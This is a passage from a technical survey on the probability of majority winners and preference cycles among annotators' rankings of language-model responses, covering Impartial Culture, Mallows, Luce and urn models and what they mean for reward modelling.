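where φ is the standard normal density. For small q, φ(y) is approximately q√(2 ln(1/q)), and the factor (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ leaves only values of q around 1/n. The square root is therefore close to √(2 ln n), and the rest of the integral is close to 1/n². The result is

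$$P(\text{majority winner}) \approx \frac{\sqrt{8\pi \ln n}}{n}$$

Raffaelli and Marsili's *A Statistical Mechanics Model for the Emergence of Consensus* gives a formula of the same form, but with a constant a quarter as large. This appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives 2.7% for 100 responses, while numerically evaluating the paper's own integral gives 8.8%.

Among 100 responses, three annotators have a majority winner about 26% of the time, and a very large odd panel has one about 9% of the time. Among 10,000 responses, the figures are 2.8% and 0.14%. Adding annotators makes a winner less likely under Impartial Culture because more people must happen to rank the same response highly.

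### Cycles anywhere among the responses

As we saw, scores can match the majority on every pair only if there are no cycles at all, even below a majority winner. Liu and colleagues prove that under IC, with at least three annotators and at least three responses,

$$P(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither m nor n. A cycle is therefore almost certain if there are enough responses. They take this as evidence that a reward model will usually be unable to represent human preferences.

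The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. Under IC, an annotator's orderings of different groups are independent, so cycles occur independently across groups. With three annotators, a group has no cycle with probability 17/18. The probability that no group has a cycle is (17/18) raised to the number of complete groups, and it falls exponentially with n.

Four annotators need a separate argument because they can't produce a cycle of three responses. Each of the three majorities would need at least three votes, or nine in total, but an annotator with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three, so there are at most eight. Four annotators can produce a cycle of four responses, but only if they hold the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, one each, or the equivalent for another cycle. The chance of that is 1 in 2,304 for each group of four responses. The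 resulting lower bound on the chance of a cycle is very weak and does not reach 50% until there are more than 6,000 responses.

For five or more annotators, the proof shows that suitable constants exist but gives no usable figure. It relies on the normal approximation for panels above some unspecified size. For smaller panels, it uses only the fact that at least one of the 6^m possible combinations of rankings produces a cycle. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't give the probability of a cycle among four to nine responses, the range many annotation projects use.

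Simulations and earlier calculations fill most of this gap. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) reports how often simulated majority preferences are intransitive under IC. Three annotators can't tie, so for them intransitivity is the same as having a cycle.

| Responses (n) | Three annotators, minimum from the proof | Three annotators, simulated | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.5% | 8.8% |
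| 4 | 5.6% | 17.1% | 26% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 32.6% | 47% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 48.9% | about 67% |

The last column uses Harrison-Trainor's figures for up to five responses. The value for six is an estimate from a simulation with 10,000 annotators, which gave 68.6%. That number is a little too high, because an even number of annotators can tie, and the simulation counted some patterns with ties as intransitive. In the same simulations, four annotators had intransitive preferences over three responses 30.7% of the time. As we have just seen, four annotators can't produce a cycle of three, so all of those cases involved ties.

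For seven to nine responses, the simulated figures give much higher minimums for the probability of a cycle than the proof does. A set of responses contains a cycle if any six of them do, so with three annotators the probability is at least 48.9% for seven or eight responses. With nine, the other three responses independently have a 1/18 chance of containing a cycle, which raises the minimum to 1 − 0.511 × 17/18, or about 52%. The proof gives minimums of 10.8% for seven or eight responses and 15.8% for nine.

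The same idea improves the bound for larger sets. With 60 responses, using groups of three shows that the probability of no cycle is at most (17/18)²⁰, or 32%. Using groups of six lowers this bound to 0.511¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For large panels, the probability actually falls faster than exponentially. Hązła and colleagues credit Mossel with the best known estimate, which is e raised to a negative power whose size is n^(5/3), up to constant factors.

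### Winners above cycles

For four responses, Gehrlein and Fishburn found a way to calculate the exact probability of no cycle in the limit of many annotators. If A and B each beat both C and D, there is no cycle, regardless of who wins between A and B or between C and D. Conversely, if there is no cycle, exactly one pair of responses beats the other two. There are six possible pairs, so the probability of no cycle is six times the probability that A and B each beat both C and D. This event involves only four contests, and there is an exact formula for their joint normal probability, which gives a 73.95% probability of no cycle.

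Four responses have a majority winner 82.45% of the time. This includes the 8.5% of all cases in which the winner beats three responses that form a cycle. By symmetry, it is equally likely that three responses form a cycle and all beat the fourth, which leaves no majority winner. In the remaining 9% of cases, all four responses form a single cycle.

For five responses there is no known exact formula, so Harrison-Trainor calculates the probabilities numerically. A majority winner exists 74.9% of the time, but only 52.7% of cases are free of cycles. So in about 30% of the cases with a winner, some of the other responses form a cycle. The patterns in which one cycle runs through all five responses add up to only 10% of all cases. Most panels that have a cycle therefore still split the responses into two groups, where a majority prefers every response in one group to every response in the other.

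The effect of consistent individual rankings, described earlier for three responses, is much larger with more responses. If a fair coin decided each contest, six responses would have no cycle only 2.2% of the time, but in a large panel under IC they have none about a third of the time. Raffaelli and Marsili make this comparison for a range of numbers of responses and find that the coin-toss estimate is far too low.

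As the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% because there are more groups of three responses, while the chance that any particular group forms a cycle stays the same. With three annotators, that chance is 1/18. With 100 responses there are 161,700 groups of three, and on average about 9,000 of them are cycles. Even among thousands of responses, one cycle prevents scores from agreeing with every majority, but scores could still agree with nearly all of them.

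### Responses, not annotators

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) misstates the theorem of Liu and colleagues. Its review of earlier work says that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast "as the annotator pool grows", but the theorem is about growth in the number of responses. The error probably arose because Liu and colleagues use n for the number of responses, while Dong and colleagues use it for the number of annotators.

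Under IC, the probability of a cycle levels off as annotators are added, at 8.8% for three responses and 47% for five. If the population instead has a clear majority on each pair and these majorities contain no cycle, adding annotators makes cycles less likely, because the panel's majorities are more likely to match the population's.

The mistake does not affect the main result of Dong and colleagues, which concerns how a reward model represents responses internally. A finer representation treats fewer responses as identical, so it exposes more comparisons that may form cycles. The correct version of the theorem would fit this argument better, since a finer representation gives the reward model more distinct responses to score.

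## When some responses are better than others

Impartial Culture (IC) treats all responses as equally good. Two standard models drop that assumption. Under the Mallows model, a large enough panel almost always has a majority winner, and it is the best response. Under the Luce model, the probability of a majority winner falls to zero as responses are added, at about the same rate as under IC. These results are compatible because the Mallows result is for a growing number of annotators and the Luce result is for a growing number of responses. The models also differ in how many responses are nearly as good as the best one.

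### The Mallows model

The Mallows model starts from a central ranking, which we can think of as the true order of quality. An annotator's ranking becomes less likely the more it departs from this order:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \frac{\phi^{d}}{Z}$$

Here d is the number of pairs that the annotator orders differently from the central ranking, φ is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ = 0, every annotator reports the central ranking. If φ = 1, all rankings are equally likely and the model reduces to IC.

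*When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) traces the idea to Condorcet. Suppose an annotator compares every pair separately, gets each comparison right with probability p, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. The resulting rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = (1 − p)/p.

For three responses with the central ranking ABC and φ = 0.8, the probabilities are as follows.

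| Ranking | Pairs reversed | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 1 | 22.8% |
| ACB | 1 | 0.8 | 18.2% |
| BAC | 1 | 0.8 | 18.2% |
| BCA | 2 | 0.64 | 14.6% |
| CAB | 2 | 0.64 | 14.6% |
| CBA | 3 | 0.512 | 11.7% |

The weights add up to Z = 4.392. A is above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, so an annotator prefers A to B with probability (1 + 0.8 + 0.64)/4.392 = 0.556, which equals 1/(1 + φ). A is above C in ABC, ACB and BAC, so an annotator prefers A to C with probability (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/4.392 = 0.592.

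Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, give a formula for any pair. If two responses are k places apart in the central ranking, an annotator prefers the better one with probability

$$\frac{k+1}{1-\phi^{k+1}} - \frac{k}{1-\phi^{k}}$$

(This is a rearrangement of their version.) The number of other responses does not matter, and the probability approaches 1 as the distance grows.

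With three annotators, A is the majority winner if at least two of them put it first. It also wins if one puts it first, another ranks the responses BAC, and the third ranks them CAB. For φ = 0.8, the probability of being the majority winner is 43.1% for A, 30.4% for B and 21.2% for C, so a majority winner exists 94.8% of the time.

| φ | A preferred to B | A preferred to C | Three annotators have a majority winner | The winner is A |
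|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (IC) | 50% | 50% | 94.4% | 31.5% |
| 0.8 | 55.6% | 59.2% | 94.8% | 43.1% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 76.2% | 96.9% | 66.9% |

Three annotators rarely produce a cycle among three responses, so differences in quality hardly change how often a majority winner exists. The differences mainly affect which response wins. Even when two thirds of annotators would prefer A to B, a panel of three picks a response other than A, or has no majority winner, a third of the time.

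### Large panels

When φ is below 1, each annotator is more likely than not to prefer A to any other given response. As the panel grows, A's expected margins therefore grow faster than the random variation in them. With a fixed number of responses, the probability that A is the majority winner tends to 1, whereas under IC it levels off below 1.

Caizergues and colleagues call the Mallows limit trivial and ask how quickly panels approach it. For three responses and m annotators they prove that

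$$1 - P(\text{A wins}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}}\;\frac{\phi^{\lceil m/2\rceil}}{1-\phi}\left(\frac{2}{1+\phi}\right)^{m}$$

where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The formula contains only the contest between A and B, because in a large panel a failure to beat the nearest rival is by far the likeliest way for A to miss out.

We can recover it by counting votes. With an odd panel, the narrowest defeat gives A (m − 1)/2 votes, which has probability

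$$\binom{m}{(m-1)/2}\frac{\phi^{(m+1)/2}}{(1+\phi)^m}$$

The binomial coefficient is close to 2^m √(2/(πm)). Each further vote that A loses multiplies the probability of the result by about φ, and summing this geometric series gives the factor 1/(1 − φ).

Ignoring the square root, each extra annotator multiplies the chance of failure by 2√φ/(1 + φ). This factor is 0.943 when φ = 0.5, so the chance halves about every 12 annotators. When φ = 0.8, the factor is 0.994, and the chance halves about every 110 annotators. The chance that C, the worst response, is the majority winner falls faster. According to another of their formulas, each extra annotator multiplies it by 0.84 when φ = 0.5.

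The formula slightly overestimates the chance that A fails for moderately sized panels. With φ = 0.5 and 25 annotators, it gives 5.2%, while exact binomial probabilities give a little over 4%.

### How many annotators are enough

A simpler bound works outside the Mallows model and for any number of responses. Suppose that an annotator prefers A to any given rival with probability at least 1/2 + δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, A fails to get a majority against one rival with probability at most e^(−2mδ²). A has n − 1 rivals, and the chance of failing against at least one of them is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

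$$P(\text{A is not the majority winner}) \le (n-1)\,e^{-2m\delta^2}$$

To bring this below 5%, we need

$$m \ge \frac{\ln\big(20(n-1)\big)}{2\delta^2}$$

If A wins each comparison with probability 2/3, then δ = 1/6. For 1,000 responses the formula gives ln(19,980) × 18 = 178.2, so 179 annotators are enough. If the probability is 55% and there are only nine responses, it gives ln(160) × 200, or about 1,015 annotators.

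The number of annotators needed depends far more on the quality gap than on the number of responses. With δ = 1/6, going from nine responses to 1,000 raises the requirement only from 92 annotators to 179, while halving the gap quadruples the requirement.

The votes on any one pair have to come from independent annotators, but different people can judge different pairs. Adding up the pairs' chances of failure is valid whether or not the failures are correlated. If each pair has its own panel, m is the number of labels per pair, so 1,000 responses need 179 labels for each of A's 999 comparisons.

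Caragiannis and colleagues use the same argument to find how many annotators it takes to recover the whole central ranking of a Mallows model. They show that any voting rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent order needs a number that grows only with the logarithm of n, and that no rule can do fundamentally better. (Their printed proof has an exponent four times too large, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to margins between −1 and 1 as if they had a range of one. This does not affect the logarithm, but anyone who calculates a panel size from it will get one that is too small.)

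For the whole ranking, the bound has to cover all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With δ = 1/6 and 1,000 responses, 291 annotators are enough for a 95% chance that every majority agrees with the central ranking, in which case there are no cycles. Under IC, a cycle among 1,000 responses is practically certain.

Finding only the best response is easier, because most rivals in a Mallows model are much worse than the second-best one. For φ = 0.5, annotators prefer A to the next four responses with probabilities of 67%, 76%, 84% and 89%. Adding up A's exact chances of losing to each rival shows that 25 annotators are enough for A to win at least 95% of the time, however many responses there are. For φ = 0.8, the probabilities begin at 56% and 59%, and about 225 annotators are enough.

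### What happens when responses are added

We should be suspicious of the model because it implies that a fixed panel can handle any number of responses. We can see why this happens from a method that Boehmer and colleagues describe for generating Mallows rankings. It takes an annotator's ranking of n − 1 responses and inserts the response that comes last in the central ranking, most often near the bottom. So adding responses while keeping φ fixed means adding worse and worse ones.

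As a result, annotators seem to agree more as the number of responses, n, grows. With φ = 0.8, an annotator contradicts the central ranking on 43% of pairs when there are three responses, 35% when there are ten and 7.5% when there are 100. The percentage falls because the number of reversed pairs grows in proportion to n, while the total number of pairs grows in proportion to n². But the share of annotators who put A first levels off at 1 − φ, or 20%.

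Boehmer and colleagues recommend a *normalized* dispersion instead. This is the expected number of reversed pairs divided by its value under IC, where annotators reverse half of all pairs on average. If it stays fixed, φ has to rise as responses are added. They prove that for large n,

$$\phi \approx 1 - \frac{h}{n}$$

where h depends only on the normalized dispersion. Adding a response then resembles adding one of random quality and pushing all the others closer together.

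For ten responses, φ = 0.8 corresponds to a normalized dispersion of 0.71. To keep that value with 100 responses, φ has to be about 0.973. Annotators then prefer A to B only 50.7% of the time, and just 3% of them put A first. It takes about 14,000 annotators to give A a 95% chance of beating just B, compared with a little over 200 when φ = 0.8. If normalized dispersion stays fixed as the number of responses n grows, the gap between the best two shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the number of annotators needed grows roughly as n².

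Their simulations show the same contrast. For each number of responses, they drew 1,000 sets of rankings and counted how often the central favorite was the majority winner. For fixed φ the proportion stayed constant as they added responses, and for fixed normalized dispersion it fell. (They counted wins by the favorite only, so the proportion of cases with any majority winner could be higher.)

They also looked at real rankings of college football teams, Spotify songs and Tour de France cyclists. In all three, a measure closely related to the normalized dispersion stayed roughly constant as the number of items changed, as the normalized model predicts. Some media outlets rank about 125 football teams and others about 245. The team with the most first places was also the majority winner in 91% of the sets of shorter rankings and 72% of the sets of longer ones. When the researchers cut the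 longer rankings down to the teams in the main division, that share rose to 91%.

These are rankings by strength, popularity or race results, and they may be a poor guide to how people judge text. Boehmer and colleagues themselves suggest that fixed φ could suit lists such as the best smartphones, where each added item is probably worse than those already listed.

### The Luce model

The Luce model gives each response a positive weight λ. An annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the ranking ABC has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If all weights are equal, the model reduces to IC.

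In a Luce model, each response has a positive weight λ, and an annotator prefers A to B with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). This is the Bradley–Terry formula assumed in reward models, with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. If the weights are distinct, the population's majority preferences have no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the majority winner.

For a panel drawn from this population, Liu and colleagues nevertheless prove that the majority winner disappears as responses are added. They assume that all weights lie between two positive constants and that the number of annotators stays fixed at three or more. The probability of a majority winner then falls as

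$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For odd panels this is the rate that Sauermann found under IC. Their exponential bound on the probability of a cycle carries over too, but its constants now depend on the number of annotators and the range of the weights.

The explicit upper bound in the theorem on majority winners is too loose to give useful numbers. Even for three annotators and equal weights, it falls below 100% only with more than 10³⁰ responses. But one idea in the proof leads to a simple approximation. Suppose each annotator gives every response a random waiting time, and the chance that the waiting time exceeds t is e^(−λt) for a response with weight λ. Ranking the responses from shortest to longest wait reproduces the Luce model.

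If A's waiting times for the three annotators are t₁, t₂ and t₃, and all are short, a rival with weight λ comes before A for both of the first two annotators with probability of about λ²t₁t₂. The remaining steps are the same as under IC, except that the weights stay in the integral. For many responses, none of them dominant, the result is

$$P(\text{majority winner}) \approx 2.784\,\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^3}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

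With equal weights this is 2.784/√n, as before. Unequal weights raise the constant, but the probability still falls in proportion to 1/√n. Suppose that 10,000 responses have scores spread evenly over four points, so that annotators prefer the best to the worst 98% of the time. The probability of a majority winner is then 5.3%, compared with 2.8% under IC. Spreading out the scores has the same effect as cutting the number of equally good responses from 10,000 to about 2,800. The weak responses hardly affect the probability, but there are still thousands of strong ones.

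Liu and colleagues tested their rate with a million simulations for each setting, using three to six annotators and 100 to 400 responses. They gave one response a weight between 1 and 1.65 and all the others a weight of 1, then estimated how often the favored response was the majority winner. For three annotators, the theoretical rate for a single response is n^(−3/2), and the simulations followed it closely. Adding this up over all n responses gives a rate of 1/√n for having any majority winner, which they did not measure directly.

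The result also holds when some annotators rank arbitrarily. One out of five or two out of seven can rank the responses in any way, even coordinating with each other, as long as their rankings are independent of the other annotators'.

### Many responses or many annotators

At the highest weight tested in these simulations, 1.65, annotators prefer the favored response to any given rival 62% of the time. With 100 responses and three annotators, it is the majority winner only about 1% of the time, by the calculation above. The sample-size bound also applies to this response, with δ = 0.122, so 254 annotators are enough to make it the majority winner among the 100 responses at least 95% of the time. For 10,000 responses, 407 annotators are enough.

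If we keep adding responses but not annotators, even a clear favorite eventually loses to one of the new responses by chance. The favorite eventually wins if we instead add annotators and keep the same responses. When both numbers grow and the favorite keeps the same lead over every rival, it wins as long as the number of annotators grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of the number of responses.

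Liu and colleagues justify holding the panel fixed by pointing out that the number of annotators is finite in practice, while a language model can generate unlimited responses. This is reasonable for the set of all responses a model could write, but less so for an annotation dataset, where people compare only a few responses to each prompt.

The order of the limits is only part of the explanation. With a fixed panel and a fixed φ, the favorite's chance of winning in a Mallows model does not fall to zero as the number of responses grows. Each annotator puts the favorite first with probability greater than 1 − φ, and it wins if two out of three annotators do so. This gives it at least a 50% chance of winning for φ = 0.5, and at least about 10% for φ = 0.8.

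The Luce model with bounded weights rules this out. If no weight is more than five times another, an annotator ranks any given response first among 100 with probability at most 5/104, or 4.8%, and this limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of responses. With φ fixed at 0.8, only two rivals come within a 60–40 split of the favorite, whether there are ten responses or a million.

| Model | Responses close to the best one, as n grows | Chance that an annotator puts the best one first | Majority winner in a fixed panel |
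|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows, fixed φ | Their number levels off | Levels off at 1 − φ | Probability stays above a positive minimum |
| Mallows, fixed normalized dispersion | Their number grows with n | Falls as 1/n | Probability probably falls to zero |
| Luce, bounded weights | All stay within a fixed range | Falls as 1/n | Probability falls to zero at about the IC rate |

The entry for the normalized model is inferred from how rarely any single response comes first. Neither Boehmer and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues prove it.

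The Luce model would behave like the first row if its weights could get arbitrarily close to zero. For example, with weights of 1, φ, φ² and so on, the best response again comes first with probability greater than 1 − φ, no matter how long the list is.

### Responses sampled from one language model

When developers sample several responses to a prompt from the same model with the same settings, the tenth response is as likely as the first to be the best. The Mallows model with fixed φ doesn't fit this process, because it requires each new response to be worse than all the earlier ones. The normalized Mallows model and the Luce model with bounded weights are more plausible, because more sampling produces more good responses as well as more bad ones. Fixed φ could suit a dataset that adds responses from progressively weaker models.

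As more responses are sampled, the number that tie for best depends on the prompt. If a question has one correct answer, half of the sampled responses may give it, and annotators may always prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. If they also have no systematic preference among the correct responses, ten responses are as likely to have a majority winner as five under impartial culture (IC). With three annotators, that happens 84% of the time, compared with 68% if all ten responses were equally good. With 20 responses, ten would be correct, and the figure would fall to 68%. Adding annotators would not identify a best response, because the correct responses are equally good.

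For open-ended prompts, quality probably varies more smoothly, and the best response's lead depends on how quality is distributed. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten responses leads the second-best by 0.54 points on average, and the best of 100 leads by 0.36. Annotators would prefer the best response to the runner-up about 63% of the time with ten responses and 59% with 100. Giving the best response a 95% chance of winning a majority vote against the runner-up would take roughly 40 annotators with ten responses and 80 with 100.

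If 100 scores were instead evenly spaced over four points, the lead would be only 0.04 points, and the same task would take more than 6,000 annotators. Which case applies depends on how many responses are almost as good as the best, which is hard to tell from their average quality or overall spread.

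## Annotators who are not independent

In most of the calculations so far, we draw each annotator's ranking independently from a known culture. But annotators on the same project may follow the same instructions, come from the same recruitment agency or copy each other's answers. Such links can raise or lower the probability of a majority winner relative to its value under Impartial Culture (IC). In a large panel, whether there is a majority winner depends on whether the annotators' shared tastes have one.

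### Similar is not the same as dependent

Annotators can give similar answers and still be independent. In a Mallows model with φ = 0.5, most annotators prefer whichever response in a pair is higher in the central ranking. But once we know the central ranking and φ, seeing one annotator's answers doesn't help us predict another's. Annotators are dependent if something else links their answers, such as a shared misunderstanding.

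Suppose annotators compare a short response with a long one, and each prefers the short one with probability 42%. If they choose independently, a large panel almost never has a majority for the short response. Now suppose the instructions are ambiguous, and with probability 30% everyone on the panel reads them as a request for long answers and picks the long response. Otherwise, each annotator independently picks the short one with probability 60%. A single annotator still picks the short response 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, but a large panel has a majority for it about 70% of the time.

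In this example, the annotators become independent once we know how they understood the instructions. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti extends this to all *exchangeable* annotators, meaning that swapping who gave which ranking never changes the probability of the result. Such annotators behave as if chance first picked a hidden culture and each of them then drew a ranking from it independently. Caizergues and colleagues, whose results require independence, point out that you can therefore solve the problem for each hidden culture and average the answers.

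For large panels the averaging is simple. If the hidden culture has a majority winner, a large panel almost certainly has the same one. If the hidden culture has no ties and no majority winner, a large panel almost certainly has none either. So, as long as ties in the hidden culture have probability zero,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}P(\text{majority winner}) = P(\text{the hidden culture has a majority winner})$$

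IC is an exception because its culture is fixed and every pair in it is tied, so the result depends on chance no matter how large the panel is.

The theorem also assumes that we could keep adding similar annotators forever, which rules out quotas. Suppose a population is split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Three annotators drawn at random produce a cycle 2/9 of the time, but a recruiter who hires exactly one annotator with each ranking gets a cycle every time. No hidden culture can produce a cycle every time, because independent draws from the three rankings sometimes coincide.

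When annotators copy each other, a panel has fewer independent opinions than annotators. If 60% of a population prefers A to B, a majority of nine independent annotators will prefer A 73% of the time. If the nine work in groups of three, and two members of each group copy the third, there are only three independent opinions, and the majority prefers A 65% of the time.

### Every tally equally likely

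The Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC), in which every tally of rankings is equally likely, is the standard example of dependent annotators. With three annotators and three responses there are 56 tallies. All three annotators agree in 6 of them, exactly two agree in 30, and all three differ in 20. Two of those 20 produce a majority cycle, one in each direction, so a majority winner exists with probability 54/56, or 96.4%, compared with 94.4% under IC.

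The two models differ because IC counts which annotator holds which ranking, and IAC does not. Three annotators can divide three different rankings among themselves in six ways, but they can all hold the same ranking in only one. All three therefore agree 2.8% of the time under IC and 10.7% of the time under IAC.

For any odd number of annotators m, the probability of a majority winner among three responses under IAC is

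$$\frac{15(m+3)^2}{16(m+2)(m+4)}$$

Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, quote this formula from the voting theorist William Gehrlein. It gives 95.2% for five annotators and approaches 15/16, or 93.75%, for large panels. (They also quote a formula for even panels, which equals 1 for two and four annotators. It must therefore count responses that win or tie every contest. If we require the response to beat both others, the probability for two annotators is 9/21, or 43%.)

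We can find the limit of 15/16 from the hidden culture. Under IAC, the hidden culture is equally likely to have any combination of shares for the six rankings that adds up to 1. Embar and Zeilberger's proof in *Counting Condorcet* leads to a short way to measure the fraction of these cultures that are cyclic.

In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rankings ACB, BAC and CBA each agree with only one of the three majorities, while the other three rankings each agree with two. If s is the combined share of the population with rankings ACB, BAC and CBA, the three margins add up to (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s. The culture can then be described by six numbers, the shares of ACB, BAC and CBA and half of each margin, which add up to s + (1 − 2s)/2 = 1/2. Apart from ties, the culture has this cycle exactly when none of the six is negative.

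The cultures that cycle in one direction correspond to six nonnegative numbers that add up to 1/2, while all cultures correspond to six nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Embar and Zeilberger match the two descriptions one to one for whole-number tallies, which guarantees that the change of variables preserves volume. Since five of the six numbers can vary freely, halving their sum divides the volume by 2⁵ = 32. The reverse cycle takes up another 1/32, so cyclic cultures make up 1/16 of the volume of all cultures, or 6.25%.

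This explains a figure from Liu and colleagues, who simulated preferences over three responses and found that approximately 6% were cyclic. They drew the shares of the six rankings evenly from all possible values, so their simulation estimates IAC's 1/16. Under IC, which they assume in their first theorem on cycles, the corresponding figure for a large panel is 8.8%. (Three annotators under IC have a cycle 5.6% of the time, which also rounds to 6%, but the simulation did not involve a panel of any particular size.)

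The volume also bears on *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, in which List (2001) proves that systematic departures from IC, however slight, can make the probability of a cycle among three options approach either 0 or 1 as the number of voters grows. He considers 0 more typical because its conditions are less demanding, but leaves the actual frequencies as an empirical question. If all cultures are equally likely, the odds are 15 to 1 in favor of no cycle. Among cultures very close to IC, with departures equally likely in every direction, the cyclic share is 8.8%, by the same geometry that gives the limit for large panels under IC.

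Two large panels drawn under IC agree on the winner only by luck, but under IAC two large panels from the same hidden culture almost always agree, because the winner reflects an actual majority in that population. This difference also matters for reward models.

### Adjusting how similar annotators are

IC and IAC are both cases of the Pólya–Eggenberger urn model. Lackner and Lackner describe an urn that starts with one ball for each possible ranking. The first annotator draws a ball, adopts its ranking, and returns it with *a* extra balls of the same kind. Each later annotator does the same with the enlarged urn. The model is IC if *a* = 0, because the urn never changes, and IAC if *a* = 1. In *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000) treat the value of *a* as a measure of how homogeneous a population is.

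The effect of the same value of a depends heavily on the number of responses. One extra ball noticeably changes an urn of six, the number of rankings of three responses, but has almost no effect on an urn of 3.6 million, the number of rankings of ten. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) therefore uses α, the number of extra balls divided by the number originally in the urn.

For three annotators we can calculate the effect exactly. The second annotator draws one of the original balls with probability 1/(1 + α), and the third does so with probability 1/(1 + 2α). If all three draw original balls, the situation is the same as under IC. If anyone draws an added ball, two annotators share a ranking, and the response at the top of it is the majority winner. Therefore

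$$P(\text{no majority winner}) = \frac{P(\text{no majority winner under IC})}{(1+\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}$$

The table gives the probability that three annotators have a majority winner.

| Model | 3 responses | 10 responses | 100 responses | Limit for many responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC (α = 0) | 94.4% | 67.6% | 26% | 0% |
| IAC (α = 1/n!) | 96.4% | 67.6% | 26% | 0% |
| α = 0.1 | 95.8% | 75% | 44% | 24% |
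| α = 1 | 99.1% | 95% | 88% | 83% |

With ten responses, IAC is practically the same as IC for any panel of realistic size. The 15/16 limit therefore holds for three responses and shouldn't be used as a general correction for annotators who resemble each other.

In the last two rows, the chance of a majority winner does not fall to zero as responses are added, because there is a fixed chance that two of the three annotators hold the same complete ranking. People who share a taste for concise answers will probably agree on many pairs, but they are unlikely to put 100 responses in the same order. The urn is useful for showing how dependence can affect majority winners, but it is a poor description of how annotators come to agree.

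### Is Impartial Culture the worst case?

So far, moving away from IC has made majority winners more common. According to the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues mentioned at the start, this always happens with three responses and very large panels if the culture's own majority preferences are consistent. Consistent here means that whenever at least half of the population prefers A to B and at least half prefers B to C, at least half also prefers A to C.

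The first step of their proof shows that cycles can keep occurring in large panels only if the culture has ties on all three pairs. Suppose a clear majority prefers A to B. A cycle would then have to run from A to B to C and back to A. For such cycles to keep occurring in large panels, at least half of the population must prefer B to C, and at least half C to A. The condition then implies that at least half prefers B to A, which contradicts the clear majority for A. The second step shows that IC produces the most cycles of all the cultures in which every pair is tied.

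The condition on ties is necessary. In the earlier example of a culture that often produces cycles, slightly more than half of the population ranked the responses ABC, and the rest split equally between BCA and CAB. If the share of ABC is exactly one half, C ties with A, so the majority preferences are inconsistent by this definition, although they contain no strict cycle. The probability of a cycle then rises from 19% with three annotators to 29% with five, and approaches 50% in large panels, where the result depends only on whether most of the panel happens to prefer C to A. If the share is slightly above one half, cycles eventually disappear as the panel grows, but the panel size required can be arbitrarily large if the share is close enough to one half.

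Sauermann finds the true worst case for independent annotators. The n responses are arranged in a circle, and each annotator starts at a random point and ranks them in order around the circle. With three responses, this gives the three equal camps described earlier. Three annotators then have a majority winner with probability 7/9, the 78% minimum mentioned earlier.

The reason is that each response has one rival that is almost always ahead of it, namely the one just before it in the circle. A response beats that rival only among annotators who start with the response itself. It is therefore the majority winner only if more than half of the annotators put it first. In any culture, a response that more than half of the annotators put first is the majority winner, so these wins are unavoidable. The rotated rankings spread the first places evenly and allow no other way to win. For odd m, the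 minimum is

$$\frac{1}{n^{m-1}}\sum_{\ell=0}^{(m-1)/2}\binom{m}{\ell}(n-1)^\ell$$

For three annotators, this simplifies to (3n − 2)/n². With ten responses, that is 28%, compared with 67.6% under IC. The comparison for three responses is below.

| Annotators | Rotated rankings (minimum) | IC | IAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77.8% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| 7 | 52.0% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
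| Limit for many | 0% | 91.2% | 93.75% |

Sauermann presents this as refuting Gehrlein's argument that a majority winner is least likely when preferences are balanced between every pair of candidates. In the rotated culture, each response loses to the one before it by (n − 1) to 1, which is far from balanced. The result is consistent with the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, which excludes cultures that have cycles of their own.

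Her minimum also applies to exchangeable annotators with a hidden culture, because their probability of having a majority winner is an average over cultures, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. It does not apply to the recruiter with quotas, whose three annotators never have a majority winner.

### Camps and tastes on a line

If 60% of a population ranks three responses ABC and 40% ranks them CBA, any odd panel has a majority winner, because one camp outnumbers the other on the panel and the panel's majorities follow that camp's ranking. But that camp may be the smaller one in the population. A, the population's majority winner, wins in 65% of panels of three and 85% of panels of 25, and C wins in the rest. Even when A wins, 40% of the population ranks it last.

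In another population, 60% of annotators are split equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other 40% rank at random. The share that prefers A to B is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 60%, and the shares that prefer B to C and C to A are the same. Every pair again splits 60–40, but the majorities form a cycle, so a large panel almost never has a majority winner. So even if we know the exact rate of agreement on each pair, we can't infer from those rates whether a majority winner exists.

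If everyone belongs to one of the three camps, the majorities are cyclic whenever no camp has more than half of the population. The camps can be unequal, as with shares of 45%, 30% and 25%. If all possible splits between the camps were equally likely, a quarter of them would be cyclic, four times the share under IAC.

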